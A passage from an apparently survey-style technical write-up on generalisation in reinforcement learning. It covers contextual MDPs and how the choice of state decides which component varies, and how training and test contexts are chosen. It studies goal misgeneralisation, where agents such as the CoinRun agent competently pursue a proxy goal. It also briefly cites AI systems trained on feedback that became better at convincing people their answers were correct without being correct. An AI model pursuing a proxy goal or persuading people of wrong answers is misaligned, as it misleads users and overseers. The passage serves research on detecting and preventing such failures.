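As in the corridor, a robust policy does badly when contexts require opposite actions, while policies that know or infer the context do much better. Amago also reaches 0.73 by remembering what happened, so most of the gain over domain randomisation does not depend on the new hypernetwork. However, Amago has many more parameters than the other agents.

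Domain randomisation was nearly as good as the other methods when the contexts overlapped, and it was sufficient on the walker. The paper's average improvement of 58.1% over domain randomisation on new contexts therefore depends heavily on how many of the benchmark's environments have non-overlapping contexts. The paper also suggests that context information can make performance worse.

Bobrin, Zisman and colleagues (2025), in *Zero-Shot Adaptation of Behavioral Foundation Models to Unseen Dynamics*, found a similar problem in behaviour foundation models, which are policies that accept a new reward function after training. When they trained a model on data from several hidden layouts, it averaged the possible futures and learned a policy that was not optimal for any layout. They added an encoder that infers the dynamics from a short sequence of steps, and returns were up to twice those of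 other methods. In one environment, the agent trained with 16 wind settings and was tested on four new ones.

Before the agent starts its task, the encoder needs a sequence that an exploratory policy has collected in the test environment. The sequence contains no rewards and the networks are not trained further, but the agent still gets information that it would have to gather during the episode in an ordinary zero-shot test. In the corridor, a practice move before the episode would raise the adaptive agent's return from 0.8145 to 0.9.

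### Contexts that change within an episode

All the calculations above assume that the context stays fixed during an episode. Biedenkapp also counts factors that change during an episode as context, and divides contexts by cause. Allogenic contexts are factors that the environment imposes, such as gravity, terrain or the weight of a load. They usually stay the same for long periods and then may change abruptly. Autogenic contexts, such as battery charge or the wear on a robot's joints, depend on the agent's behaviour or internal state and tend to change gradually.

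The classification depends on the point of view. For a delivery robot, another robot that follows a fixed route is a condition imposed by the environment. If the other robot reacts to the delivery robot's movements, the delivery robot can influence it, and Biedenkapp would call the context autogenic. His paper proposes the distinction but does not test experimentally whether it improves generalisation.

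A fixed-context test cannot show whether an agent keeps checking its conclusions. Suppose two corridor agents learn how the controls work from their first move, but only one of them ever reconsiders, updating its belief after every move. Both average 0.8145 in the test.

Now suppose the controls start normal but reverse after the first move. Both agents reach cell 3 and press right again, which takes them back to cell 2. The agent that updates its belief then presses left twice and reaches cell 4, for a return of 0.729. The other keeps pressing right and ends in cell 0, for a return of 0.

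The encoders in the world-model and shared-hypernetwork studies repeatedly use a window of recent steps, so they could in principle detect such a change. But both studies kept the context fixed within each episode, so their results do not show how quickly the agents would respond. Just after a change, most of the window still describes the old dynamics. A shorter window would drop the outdated steps sooner but contain less information for telling similar contexts apart. A robust policy without memory is not affected by outdated steps, which is a reason to prefer it when one behaviour works reasonably well in every context.

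Autogenic contexts also require planning. An experimenter could test a robot with its battery fixed at 100%, 50% and 10% to see whether it walks well at each level. The test would not show whether the robot saves enough charge to finish a long journey, because its actions have no effect on the level. To measure this, the experimenter has to let the battery run down during the episode and treat its charge as part of the underlying state. For an imposed change, such as a new surface, the experimenter can switch the dynamics partway through an episode, vary the time of the switch, and record how many steps the agent takes to recover.

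## How the choice of state decides which component varies

The same change to an environment can count as a different one of the four kinds, depending on what the designer includes in the underlying state.

### Maze walls and goal locations

Suppose two mazes are identical except that one has a wall between cell A and cell B, which is to its right. If the state is only the agent's position, the mazes have different dynamics, because P(B|A, right, c) is 0 in the maze with the wall and 1 in the other. If the state also lists the walls, the mazes have the same dynamics, because in both the agent moves right unless the state lists a wall there. The walls never move, so the initial state determines the maze, and the context changes only the initial state.

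The choice of state also decides whether moving the goal between contexts changes the reward function. If the state is only the agent's cell, stepping into cell 4 of the corridor earns 1 in one context and 0 in another, so the reward function changes. If the state also includes the goal's location, the reward function stays the same, because stepping into the goal cell earns 1 in every context.

| What differs between contexts | Component that varies if the state is only the agent's cell | Component that varies if the state also lists the feature |
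|---|---|---|
| Maze walls | Dynamics | Initial state |
| Goal location | Reward function | Initial state |
| Normal or reversed controls | Dynamics | Initial state |
| Wall colour | Observation function | Initial state |

Researchers classify similar environments differently. Kirk and colleagues list MiniGrid, a collection of gridworlds, as varying only the initial state. Weltevrede and colleagues use a four-room environment from MiniGrid and say that its doorways affect the dynamics and its goal affects the reward. Each description is correct for some choice of state.

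### Rewriting a contextual MDP as one MDP

Weltevrede and colleagues show in *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* that this rewriting works for any CMDP whose observations are Markov, meaning that they contain everything about the context that affects rewards and transitions. More precisely, if two combinations of underlying state and context produce the same observation, each action must earn the same reward in both and lead to the same probabilities for the next observation.

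If each pair (s, c) produces a single observation φ(s,c), the construction is as follows:

1. Use each observation o as a state of the new MDP.
2. Set the reward for action a in o to R(s,a,c), using any pair (s, c) that produces o. All such pairs give the same reward.
3. Set the dynamics in the same way, using the probability of each next observation.
4. Set the initial state distribution to

ρ̂(o) = the sum, over all contexts c, of p(c) × the probability that a state drawn from ρ(s|c) produces o.

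The context distribution p(c) appears only in the last step. A policy that acts on observations earns the same expected return in the new MDP as in the original CMDP, so the two have the same optimal policies. Restricting training to a few contexts changes only ρ̂. If those contexts are equally likely, ρ̂ is the average of their starting distributions.

Suppose the agent in the corridor with a reward at either end sees both its cell and which end has the reward. Five cells and two possible ends give ten states. Episodes start in "cell 2, reward left" or "cell 2, reward right", each with probability ½. If the reward is always on the right in training, every training episode starts in "cell 2, reward right". No action leads from there to a state with the reward on the left, so a test with the reward on the left begins in a state the agent could not have reached in training.

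The four-room environment also meets the condition. The context sets the goal, the doorways and the agent's starting position. The agent sees a picture of the whole grid, which shows the goal and doorways but not the starting position. The starting position has no effect on later rewards or transitions, so the observation doesn't have to include the whole context.

Weltevrede and colleagues stress that a problem can be hard even when only the starting states are new. In an example from Ghosh and colleagues, a robot has to find the otters in an unfamiliar zoo. It can follow a hand-drawn map that identifies the right enclosure, or it can look through the windows, which works 95% of the time. The map contains all the information the robot needs, so each zoo is a different starting state of the same MDP. Following the map is the best strategy in every training zoo, but in new zoos, looking through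 the windows is more reliable if the robot misreads more than 5% of the maps.

### Where the rewriting fails

The Markov condition fails if the agent cannot see something that affects what happens next. In RandomMazes, the agent sees only the patch around it. It can see identical patches in two mazes, make the same move in each, and then see different walls, so the current observation does not determine the probabilities for the next one.

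A corridor with hidden reversed controls also breaks the condition. The agent sees "cell 2" in both contexts, but pressing right leads to cell 3 in one and cell 1 in the other. If the two contexts were averaged into a single MDP, every press would move the agent left or right with equal probability, so every policy would have an expected return of about 0.38. In the real corridor, an agent that learns from its first move averages 0.8145. The averaged MDP is wrong because its controls are drawn again at every step, while the real controls stay fixed for the whole episode.

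Another correct option is to include the context c in the state, as Kirk and colleagues do by defining the full state as the pair (s, c). The context then changes only the initial state, but the agent cannot observe c, so the result is a partially observable MDP.

Another choice is to use the agent's history of observations and actions as the state, since the history is Markov even when the current observation is not. Every episode then starts with the same history, "cell 2", so the initial state is the same in both contexts. The context alters the dynamics, because pressing right extends the history with "cell 3" in one context and "cell 1" in the other.

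In the history version, the dynamics also depend on how common each context is. Averaged over contexts, the first press leads to cell 1 with probability ½ if half the episodes have reversed controls, and with probability 0.8 if 80% do. When observations are Markov, a change in p(c) affects only the starting states.

### Is the classification arbitrary?

The four-part classification may seem arbitrary if any visible change can become a change in the initial state. Visual changes can also count as changes to several components at once. *Representation Convergence* (2025) starts with one underlying MDP and a function f that turns its states into observations. It then treats the observations as the states, so each f has its own reward function, dynamics and initial state distribution.

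*A Dual-Agent Adversarial Framework for Robust Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) goes in the opposite direction, starting with a family of MDPs that differ in their states, rewards, dynamics and starting distributions. To simplify the analysis, it then splits each state into a shared part and a function φ_m that depends only on the environment m. Depending on how the state is defined, repainting the corridor could change the observation function, three other components, or only the initial state.

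Song and colleagues treat each observation function as creating its own MDP and measure generalisation over a distribution of these MDPs. Bertoin and Rachelson reply that observation variation needs no separate treatment, because all the levels of a game share the same transitions and rewards, and each level shows the agent a different part of one large state space. On their view, the problem is a single MDP, and the test measures performance over all the observations that the starting states and observation functions can produce.

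This argument is reasonable if the aim is to compare average scores. Describing the problem differently does not change any policy's return, so an agent's average over new Procgen levels stays the same.

However, Bertoin and Rachelson still treat changes in the transitions or rewards as separate and much harder problems. In one of these, the agent must maximise its worst-case return over a set of MDPs, and in another, its average return. The rewriting also makes this distinction less clear. If a robot can see how slippery the floor is, different floors are different starting states of one MDP, like the levels of a platform game.

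A single MDP shared by several levels may contain information the agent cannot see. For example, if the image in Bossfight does not show how much damage the boss can take, two levels can look the same but respond differently to the same shot. Even if the levels share an underlying MDP, the agent cannot treat its observations as that MDP's states.

### What does not depend on the description

The designer's choice of state determines which component a change to the environment affects. If the state is the agent's position, a new wall counts as a change in the dynamics, not in the reward function. A different choice of state would change this classification, but not what the designer did to the environment or what the agent can see.

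The agent's observations also limit its return. A light showing whether the corridor's controls are reversed would raise the best average return by the same amount whether we count the reversal as part of the state or part of the dynamics.

Knowing what the designer changed helps to explain failures and choose remedies. Training on recoloured images may prepare an agent for blue walls, but does not prepare it for reversed controls. If both changes are visible, rewriting the problem to include them in the state makes both count as new starting states. The rewriting also puts a new starting position in the same class as a new doorway, although the agent could have reached only the position during training.

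*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) therefore classifies a change by the part of the process that produced it, rather than by how the resulting data look. In one example, an agent starts on the left with probability 0.7 and its camera shows the correct side. Later, it starts on the left with probability 0.3 and the camera is mirrored. Both the initial state distribution and the observation function have changed, but the starting image still shows "left" with probability 0.7, so the agent may discover the changes only when it moves.

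They also tested three learning algorithms, DQN, A2C and PPO, in gridworlds where one component changed during training. The ranking of the algorithms depended on which component changed, and none was best in every case. The agents could keep learning after the change, so this was not a zero-shot test, but the results suggest that distinguishing the components is useful for more than naming them.

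The approach still depends on the choice of state. Wibowo and colleagues count a scene's layout, which would include the walls of a new maze, as part of the initial state. If the state contained only the agent's position, the same walls would be part of the dynamics under their definition.

### Other published classifications

*A Survey Analyzing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Korkmaz, 2024) also sorts work on generalisation by which part of the MDP changes. It has classes for methods that modify the rewards, the states, the transition probabilities, the policy's choice of action or the training algorithm. Many of these methods have a corresponding test, in which the experimenter runs a trained policy and applies a similar modification at each step.

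| What changes | Contextual MDP | Korkmaz | Wibowo and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial state distribution | Yes | No separate class | Yes |
| Observations | Yes | Yes, as a change of state | Yes |
| Dynamics | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reward function | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| How the policy's actions are produced | No | Yes | Yes |
| Training algorithm | No | Yes | No |

Korkmaz's survey has no separate class for a new starting position, although this could perhaps count as a change of state made only at the first step. The survey's modifications can depend on everything that has happened so far and can differ from one step to the next, so they can describe a floor that becomes slippery halfway through an episode, which the fixed context of a CMDP cannot.

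The policy class of Wibowo and colleagues covers cases where the same learned policy produces different actions because of how it runs, such as on different hardware or with lower numerical precision. Users of the CMDP, including Weltevrede and colleagues, have no equivalent class because the policy is what they are testing.

Actions are also difficult to classify. In their discussion of robustness, Xu and colleagues treat a mismatch between the action an agent chooses and the one it carries out, such as a motor failure, as uncertainty in the actions rather than in the dynamics. Reversed controls change the dynamics if an action is the button the agent presses, but if an action is the resulting movement, the dynamics stay the same and the agent's choice is carried out wrongly. The classification also depends on where the designer draws the boundary between agent and environment.

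### What to report

Readers can interpret a generalisation test under any of these classifications if its designers report three things:

- the underlying state, including whether it contains features such as walls and goals;
- the observation, including anything the agent can see about the context;
- the component that changed, given that choice of state.

The usual CMDP convention, a useful default, is to include in the underlying state only what can change within an episode. Fixed maze walls then belong to the context and affect the dynamics, while a door the agent can open belongs to the state. If the context only determines whether that door starts open or closed, it changes the initial state distribution.

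In the four-room experiment with 200 test contexts, each context had a new arrangement of doorways, a new goal, and a new position and direction for the agent. Weltevrede and colleagues describe the test as using new starting states, which is correct if the states are pictures of the whole grid. If the underlying state is only the agent's position and direction, the test changed the dynamics, the reward function and the initial state distribution together. One could not then tell from a low test return which of these changes caused the difficulty.

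The observation needs its own entry because two tests can change the same component but require different abilities. Both the four-room environment and RandomMazes can vary their walls, which alters the dynamics if the state is the agent's position. An agent that sees the whole grid can plan a route without memory, whereas one that sees only a small patch may have to explore and remember what it found.

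Wibowo and colleagues add that researchers should report which changes they tested and, where possible, how large the changes were, and should limit their claims to those changes. An agent that copes with new doorway positions may not cope with slippery floors, even though both change the dynamics when the state is the agent's position.

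## Wrong goals revealed by new initial states

An agent can get a low return from a new starting state because it has learned the wrong goal, even if it has the skills to reach the right one. Suppose the corridor agent can see a coin, reaching the coin earns the reward, and the coin is always in cell 4 during training. An agent that has learned to go to the coin and one that has learned to go to the right-hand end both get the full return of 0.9 in training. If a test puts the coin in cell 0, the second agent walks straight to the right-hand end and gets a return of 0, compared with about 0.38 for moving at random.

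In goal misgeneralisation, an agent keeps its skills in new contexts but pursues a goal that matched the reward only in training. In *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch, Langosco and colleagues (2021) presented what they believe were the first experimental demonstrations. They originally called the problem an objective robustness failure and adopted the current name in a 2022 version of the paper. Here, as in their paper, an agent has a goal if assuming so helps to predict its behaviour, whether or not its network represents the goal explicitly.

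### Lost skills, misspecified rewards and wrong goals

Goal misgeneralisation is easy to confuse with two other failures.

| Failure | What the agent does in the test | Return under the reward function as written |
|---|---|---|
| Loss of skill | Gets stuck, crashes or acts erratically | Low |
| Misspecified reward | Does what the reward function pays for, which is not what the designer wanted | High |
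| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues something that went together with the reward in training | Low |

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives an example of a misspecified reward, in which feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing people that the answers were correct, but no better at answering correctly. Its example of goal misgeneralisation is the coin experiment described below.

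Failures of skill and wrong goals also have different remedies. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of its environment. A more accurate model should reduce failures of skill, but if the agent is planning towards the wrong goal, it will reach that goal more reliably.

Koch and colleagues tested a formal way to tell a wrong goal from a lost skill. Their method compares two explanations of a path through a gridworld. Either an agent was heading for some cell, or a "device" was reacting to whatever was in front of it. For paths that led efficiently to the goal's old location, the calculated probability of an agent rather than a device was 0.9999. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorised route, it was 0.07. Simple rules, not a trained network, generated these paths, and Koch and colleagues say the calculation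 quickly becomes impractical in large environments. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) notes that their definition does not specify how low the reward has to be, so each test needs its own threshold.

### The moved coin

Koch and colleagues trained PPO agents on 100,000 levels of CoinRun for 200 million steps. As in the original game, the coin was always at the far right. For the test, they moved it to a random place that the character could reach, whereas Procgen's standard protocol would have kept it at the far right.

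The agents could still get through the levels, but they generally ignored the coin. The character sometimes ran into the coin by accident, but often missed it and carried on to the end. Recordings of a similar experiment on the web page *coinrun videos* show an agent dodging monsters and obstacles on its way to the end of the level, where it stays until time runs out and gets no reward.

Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) repeated the *CoinRun* experiment, and the agent got the coin in 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A simple policy that chose at random between moving right, jumping right and moving down to the right got it in 55.50%. Armstrong and colleagues think the trained agent may have done slightly better only because it avoided monsters, lava and getting stuck. In one level, it kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin in view behind it. Koch and colleagues scored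 their agents differently, so these percentages do not apply to the original experiment.

Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place 2%, 3%, 6% or 11% of the time. In the test, they counted how often an agent died or got stuck, and how often it reached the end without the coin. Agents reached the end without the coin less often as the share of moved coins in training increased. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, interpret the result as showing that 2% was enough to prevent goal misgeneralisation in this game. The coin may not have to move far, since on *coinrun videos* an agent trained with the coin anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect it wherever it was, although the page gives no success rate.

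Moving the coin showed that the agents were not seeking it, but did not show exactly what they were seeking. "Keep moving right" and "reach the end wall" lead to the same path until the character gets to the wall. When Koch and colleagues made the wall permeable, the character went through it all 114 times it got there, which fits "keep moving right". But the part of the network that estimates future reward gave its highest values just before the wall, and these values did not clearly depend on whether a coin was present. The policy and the value estimates had therefore learned different substitutes for the coin. Telling these substitutes apart required a change in the dynamics, because a new starting position for the coin would not have separated them.

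### Keys and chests

In another of Koch and colleagues' environments, the agent moves through a maze and earns a reward for each chest it opens. Opening a chest uses up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy. The test mazes had twice as many keys as chests, so half of the keys were useless.

The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which lowers the discounted return. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which only show how many keys it is carrying.

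Here the substitute was a useful step towards the reward, whereas in CoinRun it was a place that always coincided with the reward. Koch and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to seek keys more easily because it came across them more often than it received a reward.

### Why a test of new layouts would miss the problem

If the state includes the coin's position, moving the coin changes only the initial state, as with the goal locations in the previous section. The reward function stays the same, and going to the coin is optimal in both the training and test levels, so the test satisfies the principle of unchanged optimality. The agents failed because they had learned the wrong goal.

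In the earlier experiments by Cobbe and colleagues, the best CoinRun agents solved about 98% of new levels. The coin was at the end of those levels too, so an agent that had only learned to reach the end could have scored the same. The result is good evidence that the agents could handle unfamiliar obstacles, but it doesn't show whether they had learned to go for the coin.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues call a level non-distinguishing if every policy that is optimal for a substitute reward function R′ is also optimal for the intended reward function R. If all the test levels are non-distinguishing, an agent that pursues R′ perfectly gets the best possible test return, and running more episodes will not reveal that it has the wrong goal. A test must therefore include contexts in which the intended goal and its likely substitutes require different actions.

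Moving the coin does not always create such a context. Suppose the corridor agent starts in cell 2 and the episode ends when it reaches the coin or either end.

| Coin's position | Return if the agent goes to the coin | Return if it goes to the right-hand end |
|---|---|---|
| Cell 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Cell 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Cell 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Cell 4 | 0.9 | 0.9 |

If the four positions are equally likely, an agent that ignores the coin still gets it half the time, because cells 3 and 4 are on its way. Only cells 0 and 1 distinguish the two goals, so the test should report their results separately. Comparing the agent with a simple policy that follows the suspected substitute goal, as Armstrong and colleagues did, also shows how much of its score is accidental. Recording where the agent went helps too, since an agent that gets stuck has the same return of 0 as one that goes straight to the wrong end.

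### Separating several possible goals

A single test may rule out one substitute for the intended goal and leave others. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) shows this with robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. One test swaps the positions of the requested object and another object and keeps the instruction the same. If the arm reaches for the requested object's old location, the policy may be repeating the task it associates with the scene or going to the place it associates with the instruction.

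In a second test, the scene stays the same but the instruction requests a different object. Three policies, OpenVLA-OFT, TurboVLA and SmolVLA, still went to the location of the scene's original task. The π family of policies responded to the new instruction, but went to where the requested object had been in training. The ambiguity is the same even though these policies learn from demonstrations and not only from rewards.

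Ordinary success rates can hide the fact that a policy ignores its instructions. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) found that policies still performed well on LIBERO, a standard set of simulated robot tasks, when they received no instruction at all. But not every policy ignores its instructions. *InstructMove* (2026) tested the policy π0.5 in 100 scenes where the instruction was needed to identify the target. π0.5 lifted the correct object 53% of the time when the instruction was changed to name a different object, compared with 48% with the original instruction.

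Researchers who infer reward functions from behaviour have a similar problem, because different reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) proposes watching the same agent in more environments, chosen to rule out the reward functions that still fit. In one example, changing the distances to two rewarding states reveals which states the agent values and how it trades one off against the other.

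### Searching for contexts that separate goals

Designers may not anticipate the substitute goal an agent has learned. Abdel Sadek and colleagues search for contexts that reveal it using regret, which is the optimality gap in a single context. In the corridor, an agent that always goes right has a regret of 0 with the coin in cell 4 and 0.9 with the coin in cell 0. A search for high regret would find the context with the coin in cell 0, even if the designers did not know that the agent prefers the right-hand end.

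The paper first shows why ordinary training may not correct a wrong goal. Suppose the coin is in cell 0 in 1% of training episodes and in cell 4 in the rest. Always going right earns an average return of 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, only 0.009 below the maximum. If training stops at any policy within 0.01 of the maximum, it may stop at this one. In a test with the coin always in cell 0, the policy earns 0 instead of 0.9. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Their proof shows that such a policy can be nearly optimal in training, but not that training will find it.

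They then consider training that minimises the largest regret in any level. If the agent can observe everything about the level, one policy can be optimal in every level, with zero regret. A policy whose largest regret is within 0.01 of this minimum has a regret of at most 0.01 in every level, so its average return on any mixture of those levels is within 0.01 of the best possible. If some of this information is hidden, the guarantee has to allow for the regret that no policy could avoid.

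Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested the idea in three gridworlds: a maze with cheese usually in the top left corner, a maze with cheese usually on a dish, and a version of keys and chests. They varied the share of training levels that distinguished the intended goal from its substitute, using 0%, values between 0.001% and 10%, and 100%. They tested the agents on levels that distinguished the two.

In the corner and chest tasks, ordinary training on a fixed mixture of levels led to goal misgeneralisation until the intended goal and the proxy goal called for different behaviour in about 10% of the levels. In the dish task, about 1% was enough. The 2% that worked in CoinRun therefore can't be relied on in other tasks.

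The regret-based methods store levels where the agent seems to fall well short of its best possible return, and train on them more often. One method only reuses levels it has already encountered, while ACCEL also changes them at random. All versions learned the intended goal in the corner task when 1% of levels separated the goals. With exact regret values, ACCEL worked in all three environments at every non-zero share of separating levels tested. In the main experiments, its random changes could not turn an ordinary level into a separating one. When such changes were allowed, ACCEL could prevent the failure even without separating levels in the original mixture.

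Exact regret can rarely be calculated, because it requires knowing the best possible return. The practical version instead used the highest return the agent had achieved in the level. This worked badly for keys and chests, where the agent seldom did well by chance, so its regret was underestimated and ACCEL did worse than ordinary training. The approach also requires being able to train in the unusual levels and having a reliable reward for the intended goal there.

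A tester could use a similar search on an agent that has finished training. High regret alone would not show that the agent has a wrong goal, because the agent might be unable to solve a difficult maze. Abdel Sadek and colleagues ran another check that helps with this, testing agents in 122 mazes with the same walls and mouse starting position but different cheese positions. Agents trained with better methods or more separating levels reached the cheese in more of these positions. Some agents reached it in only some positions, so testing a single new position could be misleading.

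### Measuring preferences between objects

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested which objects agents seek when given a choice of two. They trained 108 agents to find objects with a particular colour and shape in small mazes, some with one target and others with two in succession. They then ran each agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects and recorded which object it reached first.

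Nothing in training determined how the agents should choose, but their choices were fairly consistent. A single score for each object, fitted to three quarters of the data, correctly predicted an agent's more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Preferences from the first stage of training often persisted after the second, even for features that the new target did not have. Knowing an agent's latest task may therefore not be enough to identify which objects it is likely to substitute for the target.

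In Brown and Young's tests, shape usually mattered more than colour. Koch and colleagues found the opposite. Their agent, trained to reach a yellow gem, almost always chose a yellow star over a red gem. Brown and Young trained each agent only once, with one algorithm and one type of network, so neither result shows which feature other agents will prefer.

### Was there a correct goal to learn?

One can object that the CoinRun agents did nothing wrong, because if the coin is always at the end, the rewards fit "get the coin" and "reach the end" equally well. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls this goal-environment ambiguity, meaning that two objectives have the same optimal policies in every training environment. Under this ambiguity, a training method that may return any capable agent with an optimal training score may return one with the unintended goal. Koch and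 colleagues accept that expecting the agent to choose the coin may seem unreasonable. In their view, this ambiguity makes the problem difficult, and the agent can learn the intended goal only if the algorithm happens to favour it.

The objection is right that going to the end is not evidence that the algorithm learned badly from its rewards. Similarly, whether the yellow star was the wrong choice depends on whether someone wanted gems or yellow objects. But a designer who wants the coin still needs to know what the agent will do when the coin moves. It is fair to conclude that this training did not produce the intended goal, and anyone reporting the test should say whether the training data could have distinguished that goal from the alternatives.

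The objection is much weaker if training includes some levels that separate the two goals. In the corner task, 1% of the levels rewarded the mouse for going to the cheese and not to the corner. Only going to the cheese earned the maximum return, so the training data determined the right goal, but ordinary training still produced agents that favoured the corner.

When the training data fit more than one goal, a little more information may be enough to identify the intended one. Armstrong and colleagues let an agent explore 50 levels with moved coins but no rewards. Their method produced two candidate reward functions, one for the coin and one for the right-hand end, and a person could choose between them by looking at one picture for each. After further training with the chosen function, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of test levels, compared with 59.13% for the ordinary agent and 65.42%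 for an agent that pursued both candidates without a person's choice. The further training used levels with moved coins, so this was not a zero-shot test. The method is also proprietary, which makes the result hard for others to check.

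## Choosing the training and test contexts

A generalisation test should vary whatever will vary in deployment. The designer can start by listing these differences, which component of the Markov decision process each one affects, and whether the agent will be given information about it.

### Starting from deployment

Kirk and colleagues treat the simulator and the real world as parts of one CMDP, in which a robot trains in simulated contexts and is tested in real ones. The designer can set the friction or lighting in simulation and could give the agent those values. A real robot usually doesn't receive them, so a policy that needs them as inputs may not work outside the simulator, and the test should hide them too. The robot's task normally stays the same, so the test doesn't need new goals.

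Domain randomisation widens the range of simulated contexts in the hope that reality will be close to some of them. Testing on real robots is slow, so Kirk and colleagues would like a benchmark that also simulates the move to reality. They warn that researchers could fit their methods to this simulated gap instead of the real gap between simulation and reality.

For the self-driving car described earlier, all four components can differ. The last column suggests how the agent might find out about each change.

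| What differs | Component | How the agent finds out |
|---|---|---|
| Destination | Reward function | It receives the destination as an input |
| City | Initial state distribution | It sees the streets around it |
| Weather and time of day | Observation function | It can judge them from the camera image |
| Road surface | Dynamics | It has to infer the grip from the car's response |

Engineers may be able to train a self-driving car only in certain cities or in good weather. If they train it in three cities on dry days, they can test it in a new city on a dry day, in a training city in the rain, and in a new city in the rain. Xu and colleagues also include the seasons among the conditions a car should handle.

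A list of physical conditions may still omit legal ones, such as speed limits. Biedenkapp gives the example of the German Autobahn, which has no general speed limit, so a car must adjust as soon as it enters a neighbouring country. The car can cross the border during a journey, so under the usual convention the country belongs in the underlying state, not the context.

In medicine, Kirk and colleagues consider each patient a context. Patients respond differently to the same treatment, and their medical histories only partly explain why. A test of generalisation to new patients has to exclude all of the test patients' records from the training data. If a patient's visits are split between the two sets, the test set includes a training context.

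### Seeds and settable factors

Many environments generate each context from a random seed, a single number that determines many features at once. In others, which Kirk and colleagues call controllable, the designer can directly set features such as friction or the number of obstacles.

Cobbe and colleagues used seeds in CoinRun because they provide as many levels as anyone needs and make the training levels easy to count. But seeds are not ordered by difficulty or layout, so the designer cannot use them to request a slightly harder level or one with darker lighting.

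*C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) gives the example of Leaper, a Procgen game in which the player crosses several lanes. Procgen's users can choose between an easy and a hard mode, but they cannot choose the number of lanes. Levels vary widely within the easy mode, and some are harder than levels in the hard mode.

With seeds alone, a designer can therefore vary only how many contexts the agent trains on. Kirk and colleagues distinguish three options:

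- Training on one level and testing on all of them is so difficult that they found no purely seed-based benchmark that does it.
- Training on a small set, such as Procgen's 200 levels, shows whether the agent learned more than those levels.
- Training on all levels except a few held out for the test shows little more than whether the agent memorised its training levels.

They nevertheless recommend the last option as the minimum for all reinforcement learning research, because it is closer to real use than testing an agent in its training environment.

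The natural test set is the full distribution of levels, since a random sample would only estimate the average over that distribution. *DRED* (2024) excludes the training levels from its Procgen test. This makes little difference when the number of levels is almost unlimited, but it matters when there are few. Suppose an environment has 1,000 levels, and an agent solves all 200 of its training levels but only half of the others. It solves 60% of the full set and 50% of the new levels.

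When factors can be set directly, the designer can choose a separate range for each feature. *NASimJax* lets the designer vary its simulated computer networks by seed or by density setting. A new seed gives another network with the same average density of connections and weaknesses, while a new density setting changes that average. Agents trained on sparsely connected networks generalised better, even to networks denser than any in training. Finding this with seeds alone would have meant generating many networks and measuring the density of each.

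Kirk and colleagues recommend combining seeds, which provide variety, with settings that let the designer control particular changes. Obstacle Tower, a 3D climbing game, generates its layouts from seeds but lets researchers control its visual features. In an environment like this, a designer could train an agent on 200 layouts with brick walls, then test it on the same layouts with stone walls, on new layouts with brick walls, and on new layouts with stone walls.

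C-Procgen adds this kind of control to Procgen, with over 200 settings across the 16 games, including the agent's speed and jumping ability, the size of the map and the rewards. Each step is only about 10% slower than in Procgen. However, Tan and colleagues did not provide a standard test protocol, and they warn that studies with different settings will be hard to compare.

Both approaches can produce contexts that no agent could solve, such as a maze whose exit is walled off. The generator in *NASimJax* checks that every computer the agent must take over has a weakness the agent can exploit, and adds one if necessary. Without such a check, an agent might fail an episode only because the task was impossible.

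### Interpolation, combinatorial interpolation and extrapolation

Kirk and colleagues illustrate the main choices with friction and gravity. In each training context, either friction or gravity is set to 1 and the other to a value between 0.5 and 1, so the agent never trains with low friction and low gravity together.

| Friction | Gravity | Type of test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | Interpolation |
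| 0.5 | 0.9 | Combinatorial interpolation |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | Combinatorial interpolation |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | Extrapolation in friction |
| 1.1 | 1.5 | Extrapolation in both |

Interpolation tests the agent on values inside the training range. Combinatorial interpolation tests it on combinations of values that it has seen only separately in training. Extrapolation tests it on at least one value outside the training range. Kirk and colleagues expect a test to be harder when more factors are outside their training ranges, and easier when training includes some contexts in which friction and gravity vary together. A designer can also leave a gap in the training range, for instance by training with friction from 0.2 to 0.4 and from 0.8 to 1, and testing at 0.6.

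Kirk and colleagues also describe combinatorial interpolation geometrically, as testing inside the convex hull of the training contexts. This is the smallest region that contains those contexts and the straight line between any two points in the region. In this example, the hull contains only points where friction and gravity add up to at least 1.5. It includes (0.8, 0.8), but not (0.5, 0.9) or (0.5, 0.5), which they count as combinatorial interpolation in their own example. Reporting the actual values avoids this ambiguity.

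Combining familiar values can also produce unfamiliar physics. An object sliding on a flat floor slows down at a rate proportional to friction times gravity. This product is between 0.5 and 1 in every training context, but only 0.25 when both factors are 0.5, which is well outside the experience of a robot that has to stop on a slippery floor. With friction at 1.1 and gravity at 0.8, the product is a familiar 0.88, even though the friction is outside the training range. The range of each factor is therefore not enough to judge how hard a context is, and neither is the product, because gravity affects more than sliding.

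### Factors without an order

Ranges work well for friction, mass or the number of obstacles, because the values of these factors have an order. Kinds of goal usually have no order. For example, "open the drawer" is not between "close the door" and "pull the lever", so a new goal can't be inside or outside a range.

For an unordered factor, Kirk and colleagues count only the values that occurred in training as familiar. A designer can still test new combinations, such as a familiar action with a familiar object that the agent has not handled in that way before. XLand's new combinations of known relations were a test of this kind, whereas a new relation would be extrapolation. They expect difficulty to increase in this order:

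1. interpolation in an ordered factor;
2. new combinations that include an unordered factor;
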